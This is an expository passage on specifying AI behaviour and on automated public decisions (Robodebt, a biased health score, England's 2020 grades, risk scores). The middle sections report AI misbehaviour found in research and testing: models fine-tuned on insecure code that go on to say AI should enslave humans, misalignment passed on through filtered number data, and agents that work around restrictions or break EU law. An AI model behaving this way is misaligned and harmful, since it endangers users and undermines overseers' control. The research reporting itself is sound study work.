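Finally, the robot plans for the worst case. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or 10 points, and crossing two of them would save 4 points of travel. The shortcut gains 4 points on average, so a robot that maximised the average would take it. But the shortcut loses 16 points in the worst case, so this robot goes round the lava.

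Averaging over the possible rewards produces another fixed reward, with the usual weaknesses. Cautious planning provides the protection, but it depends on the inference to identify where caution is needed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They also did better when lava registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on another, because they headed for squares that registered as targets on both. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

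The designers in these tests were simulated, so their mistakes may not resemble those of real people. The method also makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. It cannot help if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one, and it requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in a complicated world.

Later work mostly involved the designer more. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment and used the same kind of inference to combine them. Mindermann and colleagues (2018) had the system choose questions to ask the designer. He and Dragan (2021) had it propose new environments that might expose a flaw in the current reward. These methods still relied on weighted sums of hand-chosen features, which is very different from how developers specify the behaviour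 of a language model.

### Language models and their written rules

Some developers of language models publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents are statements of intent, but they also become part of the specification when developers use them to create or grade training examples.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against three such documents, using 20 prompts for each rule. Their main measure was deliberately lenient, since each developer's own model judged whether that developer's models had followed its rules. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's rules came from an older research system called Sparrow, so they may not describe what Google wanted from the models tested. The researchers also selected many of the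 prompts to be difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer violations.

A model can score low without doing anything its developer would dislike. Under one of OpenAI's rules, a model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic safety advice and a disclaimer. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them as failing. The explanations broke the rule's wording but served its purpose. If OpenAI had used those judges to train a model, the model could have learned to withhold CPR instructions.

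*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own, more recent test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but was 84% for the later GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the Model Spec, because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote the current version. GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, which may have helped it score highest.

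Each prompt in OpenAI's test comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The note says only one haiku is acceptable. Guo and Wolfe say the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but the notes made grading more accurate, so even a strong model given the whole document sometimes needed help to find the meaning OpenAI intended.

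Models also differ in how they apply the same rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three models judged 5,000 answers against OpenAI's rules. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of them as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude judged that leaving out established science broke the rule on accuracy.

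### Rules that conflict with each other

Some violations may be unavoidable because two rules conflict. To look for such cases, Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and compared the answers of twelve models, which disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of them. On 1.1% of requests in a random sample, all five of OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec. Among requests on which those five disagreed strongly, the share was 5.1%. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

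This evidence is indirect, because models can also disagree when their developers trained them differently, and they can all fail on a request that is merely difficult. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the text itself in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They split the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, which make more than 80,000 pairs, and grouped related rules with the same level of authority. A language model then looked for conflicts. For each one, it had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

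The model reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. One arises when a user pastes in faulty code and asks the model to add comments and reply with only the code. The model should change only what the user asked it to change, but code should normally run. Another arises when a program requests a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The model should translate without comment, but it should also point out false premises.

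Not all five are equally convincing. In one, a user who has put a child at risk asks the model to say she is not a bad mother. Under one rule, the model *may* be polite to avoid making some personal worries worse, and under another it must not flatter. A model that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, so by the researchers' definition this is hardly a conflict. The structured search was still useful, because when the researchers gave a model the whole document and asked for conflicts, it reported 16, and none was real.

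There are only five conflicts among the 405 rules, and OpenAI can fix them by deciding which rule takes priority. Getting a model to follow clear rules is harder. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of agents on tasks where they could break European Union law. Average compliance rose only from 31% to 44% when the agents received the text of the law and worked examples of the exact breaches to avoid.

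Publishing compliance scores could also distort the rules. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how well their models follow their specifications, but warns that pressure to score well could lead them to write vaguer rules or drop difficult ones. The score would then be a proxy that developers themselves have an incentive to exploit.

### Narrow training with broad effects

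Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans or offering violent advice. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

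The researchers discovered this effect by accident, named it emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025. Experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who later produced it with other kinds of training data.

The 6,000 examples were consistent with a model that writes bad code but is otherwise normal, and also with one that is harmful in general. Training produced a model closer to the second. No reward was involved, so the model was not exploiting a proxy.

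Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. A programmer who secretly gives a user dangerous code is probably malicious, unlike one who supplies it for a lesson.

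Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. Some found patterns of activity that seem to correspond to a malicious persona, and found that training on bad examples strengthens these patterns. Others found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared a "direction" in their internal activity.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both accounts. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern, which counts against the idea that training simply switches on an evil persona.

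Li and colleagues also found that the direction was not always shared. In one model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced very similar directions (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but bad medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated ones (−0.04). Presenting the same content in a different form, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

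These results only partly explain the effect. The distance depends only on the prompts, so it would be the same if the training answers had been harmless. It can therefore help predict where bad behaviour will spread, but not whether training will cause any. The scores also came from a language model whose ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. The account based on intention may still be right about why the examples have a harmful effect at all.

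In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before the extra training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that convincingly taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

Checking the training data is not a complete safeguard either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a person reading the numbers would have seen nothing wrong.

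The damage is also hard to measure, because many studies reuse the original eight questions and report one overall rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with nearly the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so a fix that lowers the rate for one may not work for another.

Developers have met similar surprises in their own models. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes acted harmfully as an agent. The company did not at first know why, or which remedies would work beyond the cases it had caught. It reports that changes to its training have since made its models substantially better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring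 before restoring limited use. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

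## Automated decisions in public services and health care

Unlike OpenAI, which paused its faulty model, the Australian government kept a faulty welfare program running for almost three years after newspapers widely reported its mistakes. The program, which became known as Robodebt, looked for overpaid benefits and demanded the money back. Its main rule was to take a person's income for a period, often a whole year, and spread it evenly across that period. The program did not learn from data or pursue a reward.

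### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office records the total each employer paid over a longer period. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had compared the two figures for years before the Robodebt scheme. Staff then treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. They chose about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. A Royal Commission later investigated Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

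In May 2015 the government adopted a package of measures against welfare overpayments and fraud, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It expected most of the savings to come from matching incomes on a much larger scale. The department planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, with as little work by staff as possible. It wrote to each person and asked them to explain the mismatch online. If the person did not reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt.

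Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The employer's total for the year is A$26,000, which the program divides by 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the program assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

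The program treats this person, who owes nothing, as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450, so the supposed debt over 13 fortnights would be A$5,850. A 10% penalty, which the department added to debts, would bring the bill to A$6,435.

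Averaging works for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period. It would also have worked here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the program would then have put all A$26,000 in the first half of the year. But employers only had to give the financial year.

People who move on and off benefits rarely have steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Peter Whiteford, the social policy researcher who wrote the article, had warned about averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

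People who did reply could still end up with a false debt. The website showed them the employer's name and the total for the period, and many confirmed the total because it was correct. Nobody warned them that the program would then average it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the general weakness that people can supply only the evidence that the software has a field for. In one case, an assessor was filling in a form used to decide how much home care a patient would get, and recorded no foot problems because the patient's foot had been amputated.

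By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### What officials knew

Some of Robodebt's faults look like ordinary failures of foresight. The department had not tested the website's screens with users. It wrote to former recipients at addresses that were years out of date. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. So many people needed help that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff, which reduced the savings.

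A proper trial would have exposed most of this. The department ran pilots in 2015, and only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, averaging would decide most cases, but the department launched the full system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. This is close to what Merton called the imperious immediacy of interest, since officials wanted the savings too much to examine anything else closely.

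Officials had identified the problem with averaging before the scheme existed. When the department first set out the idea in June 2014, it mentioned no legal obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. It then consulted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, and an official there wrote in November 2014 that averaging "does not accord with legislation", in an email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's own lawyers gave similar advice. A February 2015 briefing to ministers said that the plan would need a change in the law, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet said that it would not. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

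The Royal Commission thought nobody closely involved could have believed that the plan no longer included averaging. However, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them the program would not use averaging. A senior official at Social Services relied on such assurances, later discovered they were false, and in 2017 intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The anti-corruption commission found that both officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, but it had too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for welfare policy in 2015. His submission that year contained 51 proposals, and he relied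 on his department's advice.

On this account, the department ran a different policy from the one ministers approved, and even a minister who read every page would not have found the rule that caused the harm. Besides deception, the commission blamed a rushed timetable, heavy pressure on staff and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the program.

By January 2017 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister to explain why averaging produced false debts, so ignorance does not explain why the scheme continued. Ministers defended it and attacked its critics. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the program's rules followed the law, and ministers cited the report for years. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected the individual cases but ignored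 the reasoning. In August 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion as the tribunals in draft advice, which was never finalised. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser had rejected the practice.

The Australian Government's *Government Response* reports that the department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the later versions of the program, so about four-fifths came after the public warnings. Not every review led to a debt, let alone a false one. Still, a designer who had merely failed to foresee the problem could have prevented most of the harm once warned.

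In 2021 Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, recalled the saying that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The evidence about the Cabinet proposal and the Ombudsman had not yet emerged.

### Compensation

In 2020 the government announced refunds of A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.75 billion of debts. A class action settlement then provided about A$112 million in payments. Lawyers reopened that settlement in 2024, using evidence from the Royal Commission, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion,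 well above the A$1.7 billion that the whole package was supposed to save.

Most robodebt victims are still waiting for compensation. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). In September 2026 the government announced that it would exempt the money from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed the bill the same month (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that financed the lawsuit is appealing against a ruling that halved its A$71 million commission (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

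### A health score that predicted cost

A health algorithm widely used in the United States went wrong without anyone hiding anything. Hospitals and insurers there run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing, appointments and help with their medicines. Places are limited, so many use software to find the patients who need them most. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

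The model used insurance records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The software referred others with above-average scores to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The model predicted costs well, as intended, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cutoff for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed that their diabetes and high blood pressure were more severe.

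The reason was that hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer access to care and differences in treatment both probably contributed. Patients who need care and do not get it have low recorded costs, and the model rated patients with low costs as healthier.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No forecast can fully match this result, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors had already recorded, so the researchers also trained three new models on the same data and changed only what each one predicted.

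| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Replacing cost with illness as the target nearly doubled the Black share, with no new information about anyone. The designers' choice of target made this much difference even though cost and illness are closely related. Cost was a worse measure of need for one group than for another from the start, whereas the cleaning robot's proxy failed only when the robot pursued it too far.

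Outside researchers found the fault because they could compare the scores with patients' health. The hospital had the same records, but checking whether the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. The researchers and the developer then tried having the model predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same scores by 84%.

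News reports identified the product's seller as Optum, a health services company. Optum replied that the score was only one input and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered more. Doctors at the hospital did enrol some patients whom the score had underrated, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that this corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than a better target would have.

The number of chronic illnesses is a proxy too. Someone who seldom sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file, so the study may have understated the difference in health. The hospital also aimed to help patients whose health the programme could improve, and neither target measures that.

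### England's exam grades in 2020

The government cancelled England's exams in 2020 when the pandemic closed schools, but universities still needed grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most admissions. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades as close as it could to that of earlier years. Ofqual also wanted each student to receive a fair grade, and the two aims turned out to conflict.

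Teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Their grades were generous. About 38% were an A or the top grade, A*, compared with about 25% of real results in 2019. For most classes, Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' ranking and discarded their grades. It calculated the share of each school's students who should get grade k in a subject:

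Pₖ = Cₖ + r · (qₖ − pₖ)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The model used earlier exam results to predict how many of this year's class (q) and how many of the school's previous students (p) would get the grade. If this year's class had stronger earlier results than previous students, q was larger than p and the school's share rose. The proportion of the class whose earlier results could be matched is r.

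Suppose that 10% of a school's history students used to get an A. Students' earlier results predict that 20% of this year's class will get one, compared with 15% for previous classes, and Ofqual has those earlier results for every student. The model sets this year's share at 10 + (20 − 15), or 15%, which is three As in a class of 20. They go to the next three students in the teacher's ranking after any who receive an A*, regardless of what those students could have achieved in an exam.

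A brilliant student at a school with a weak record could therefore lose a grade because of the results of students who had left years before. If nobody at the school had earned an A* and the current class looked similar to previous ones, the model would not award one. Likewise, if one student in 20 usually failed, the model was likely to give one in 20 a failing grade again.

The formula is unreliable for small classes. In a class of four, each student is 25% of the distribution, and the results of a few past students don't reliably predict those of the next few. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades alone for the smallest groups, of about five or fewer, and a mixture of teachers' grades and the formula for groups of up to about 15. This was statistically sound, but teachers' grades were higher than the formula's, and private schools had more small classes, so their students benefited more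 often. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form colleges, which tend to have large classes.

Students received their results on 13 August, and about 39% of the grades were lower than those their teachers had submitted. The national results met much of what the education secretary had asked for, with about 28% of grades at A or A*. Ofqual also reported that gaps between different groups of students were similar to those of previous years. But some students had lost university places without sitting an exam.

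In July, before grades were issued, a parliamentary committee warned that the system might be unfair to some groups, and statisticians had asked for more outside scrutiny. Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results, but teachers had not ranked students that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. The test therefore assumed that teachers would rank everyone perfectly.

On 17 August, after days of protests, the government backed down and let students keep whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the model's. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, and some universities had far more qualified applicants than places. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told MPs in September that the basic mistake had been to think the public would ever accept such a system. Adjusting the formula could have moved the unfairness from some students to others, but without an exam or other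 work to mark, the formula had little information about how any individual would have done.

### When accurate predictions don't help

Ofqual's model lacked information about individuals, but the health score predicted costs well and still directed help to the wrong people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing a prediction system is a change of policy. Developers usually check whether the predictions come true, but institutions should instead find out whether people end up better off than they would have been without the system.

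A model that is accurate on its developer's data may not be accurate elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of a sepsis warning model sold to hospitals by the software company Epic. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About 7% of patients had sepsis, so roughly one alert in eight was correct. Staff who see so many false alarms may stop paying attention to the alerts.

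Other systems predict accurately but seem to have little effect on outcomes. Wisconsin's schools use a model to identify students who may drop out. The model sorted students by risk accurately, but a study suggested that it had little or no effect on graduation. The same study found that information about a student's school and district predicted dropping out nearly as well as individual data did, which suggests that help might be better directed at struggling schools than at individual students. At Georgia State University, by contrast, a randomised trial found that a data-guided advising scheme raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The scheme gave students advice as well as scores, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the predictions.

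Even a perfect forecast of who will do badly can be the wrong basis for deciding whom to help. What matters is:

benefit = risk without help − risk with help

Imagine a college that can tutor 100 students and has two groups to choose from.

| | Dropout risk without tutoring | Dropout risk with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk students | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Medium-risk students | 40% | 20% | 20 |

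A risk score would give every place to the first group and prevent a tenth as many dropouts. The college would need to estimate both columns, ideally from an experiment that offered tutoring at random. A college may still prefer to help the students in the worst position, but it should say so, because that aim differs from preventing as many dropouts as possible.

### Judges and risk scores

Officials can also ignore a prediction or use it for their own purposes. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which caseworkers received software that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The software estimated the effect of each programme, which should have avoided the college's mistake, but the caseworkers largely disregarded its suggestions.

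More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied one such tool, which Virginia had introduced to help judges identify nonviolent offenders who could safely avoid prison. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

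Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. Judges continued to treat youth as a reason for mercy, as they long have, because a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. Their leniency is better described as a disagreement with the tool's designers about what a sentence is for than as a prediction error, though a researcher who looked only at reoffending would count it as an error.

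Discretion can also bring back a problem that a tool was meant to reduce. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Stevenson found in earlier work that releases rose only slightly and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges there were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

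The effect of a score is hard to isolate when it is introduced alongside other reforms. In 2017, New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail and began requiring judges to consider an algorithm's assessment, so either measure could explain a later change in the number of people in jail.

### Decisions that change the data

Prediction systems learn from records that earlier decisions produced. In an example from the 1990s that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a model learned that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the model to send home patients it rated low-risk would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

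Courts have a related difficulty, because they can see whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge has released that defendant. If judges jail people who seem unreliable in person, the defendants they release will be safer than jailed defendants with similar files. A model trained on released defendants may then underestimate the risk of those who were jailed.

A prediction can also help make itself come true. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. If the borrower defaults, the bank records the prediction as correct and uses that record to train its next model. A prediction can also lead people to prevent the outcome. If a school successfully helps every child whom a model marks as likely to drop out, those predictions will all look wrong.

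### Against predictive optimisation, and for it

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that such problems are serious enough to cast doubt on the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about them. They reviewed 387 reports and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and compared the developers' claims about each with the same list of objections.

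In the cases above, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the system may predict something other than what the institution cares about, and the people in its training data may differ from those it judges. Wang and colleagues add that many social outcomes are hard to predict because lives depend on events that no record contains. People may also change their behaviour to improve their scores. Letting people challenge decisions uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

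Every objection applied in some form to all eight systems, and Wang and colleagues thought redesign would not easily resolve the objections. They conclude that developers should have to show that a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. However, they chose the eight systems for their importance, not at random, and showing that an objection applies to a system does not measure how much harm the system does.

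Defenders of these tools compare them with the decisions people make without them. Jon Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City to simulate an algorithm deciding whom to release before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), they estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates and similar failures by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing failures. Because the records couldn't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they compared judges who released many people with judges who released few.

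These figures assume that courts follow the algorithm, but Virginia's judges did not do so consistently. Judges may also have had aims besides preventing missed hearings. But even a fraction of a 42% reduction would keep many people out of jail, and it would be odd to reject an algorithm for mistakes that judges make more often.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and others also explained when a prediction is enough to make a decision. Someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the rain and its benefit is obvious. Someone considering a rain dance also needs to know whether the dance works. Release before trial is fairly close to the umbrella example, since the harm a court wants to avoid is the one it predicts. Tutoring is closer to the rain dance, because the decision depends on whether tutoring helps. The distinction is useful, but pretrial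 release does not fit it perfectly, because jail can itself affect a person's later behaviour, for example if they lose their job.

Mullainathan can support redesign by pointing to the health score whose bias he helped expose. Giving the score a new target removed most of the measured bias, whereas changing how thousands of doctors treat their patients would be much harder. Wang and colleagues could answer that the redesigned score still relies on a proxy, and that the product was widely used before anyone outside the company checked it.

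Cost is another argument in favour. Liu and colleagues cite work by Jens Ludwig and others which compares a programme's benefits to people with its net cost to the government:

value for money = benefits to people / net cost to the government

Software that works in one city is cheap to copy to another. If it saves the government at least as much as it costs, for instance by keeping low-risk defendants out of jail, it pays for itself, and economists call the ratio of its benefits to its net cost infinite. But a model may perform worse in a new place, as the sepsis test shows, and the buyer also has to pay for local testing, training and maintenance.

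All four critics are also listed as co-authors of Liu and colleagues' paper, which is less critical of prediction and recommends that institutions compare each system with the alternatives. The alternative is often a set of manual rules. Studies of American housing vouchers found that local priority rules mixed health needs with ties to the area and old ideas about who deserves help, and nobody had designed the rules to achieve a particular result. A model could improve on such rules or just reproduce them at greater expense.

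An institution can make that comparison only if it has decided what it wanted. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that American agencies often leave that decision to the vendor because they buy prediction software the way they buy equipment. When a defendant challenged Wisconsin's use of a risk score in sentencing, the state's highest court could not establish how the software took account of gender. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about their algorithms. Only one jurisdiction provided both its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

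## Whether to delegate, and on what terms

An agency that knows what it wants from a policy still needs a baseline to judge the policy against. The useful baseline is the person who would otherwise decide, since that person also makes mistakes and every policy looks bad compared with perfect decisions.

American courts show how poor human decisions, the alternative to delegation, can be. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that the same judge is inconsistent from one day to the next. Judges also release many high-risk people before trial while jailing low-risk ones. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

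### One mistake or a new one every round

Terrucha and colleagues built their 2024 model to isolate one difference between acting and delegating, the timing of mistakes. The simulated players play the six-player collective-risk game with a 90% risk of loss. Each intends to follow one of five strategies, which match the ready-made delegates in the laboratory experiment: always pay 0, always pay 2, always pay 4 units, reciprocate what the others paid, or compensate for it.

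Each of these strategies specifies four payments: one for the first round, and one each for when the others have averaged 0, 2 or 4. All players make mistakes with the same probability, ε, whatever their strategy.

| How the player takes part | Where a mistake can enter |
|---|---|
| In person | Each round's payment |
| By programming a delegate | Each of the four settings |
| By picking a ready-made delegate | The choice of delegate |

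Suppose all six players mean to pay 2 in every round, and ε is 5%. In person they make 60 payments over ten rounds, and the chance of getting every one right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If they program delegates, only two of each player's settings are used while everyone is paying 2, so the chance of no mistakes is 0.95¹², or 54%. If they pick ready-made delegates, it is 0.95⁶, or 74%. Players who delegate therefore have far fewer opportunities to make a mistake. These percentages are not the groups' chances of success, because some mistakes are harmless overpayments and a wrong setting can do damage in round after round.

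The model also includes a population of 100 players, who tend to copy the strategies of others who earn more. Without mistakes, the three fair strategies (always 2, reciprocal and compensatory) divide the population about equally, and groups nearly always succeed. Mistakes allow the strategy of never paying to spread, and when mistakes are rare, it spreads fastest among players who act in person.

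Groups with programmed delegates succeeded more often than groups acting in person when ε was below about 16%. Groups with ready-made delegates kept this advantage up to about 45%. When ε was between 10% and 16%, groups with programmed delegates reached the target more often than groups acting in person despite paying in less, so larger contributions alone do not explain the advantage.

In another version, players could choose whether to delegate. Delegation prevailed when ε was below about 9% for programmed delegates and 38% for ready-made ones. By contrast, real players in the earlier laboratory experiment were more willing to delegate again if they had programmed their own delegate.

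Terrucha and colleagues gave every kind of mistake the same probability because nobody had measured the actual rates. Filling in a form about hypothetical rounds may well be harder than deciding what to pay now. If people got 20% of their settings wrong but only 2% of their payments, then under the model they would have no reason to program a delegate.

The same ε also doesn't produce the same number of wrong payments. Suppose a player wants the delegate that always pays 2 but picks another by mistake. If the rest of the group pays 2, the reciprocal and compensatory delegates will also pay 2, and the delegate that always pays 4 will only help. Only one of the four possible wrong choices makes the group miss its target. Part of the advantage of ready-made delegates therefore comes from most of the options being nearly interchangeable.

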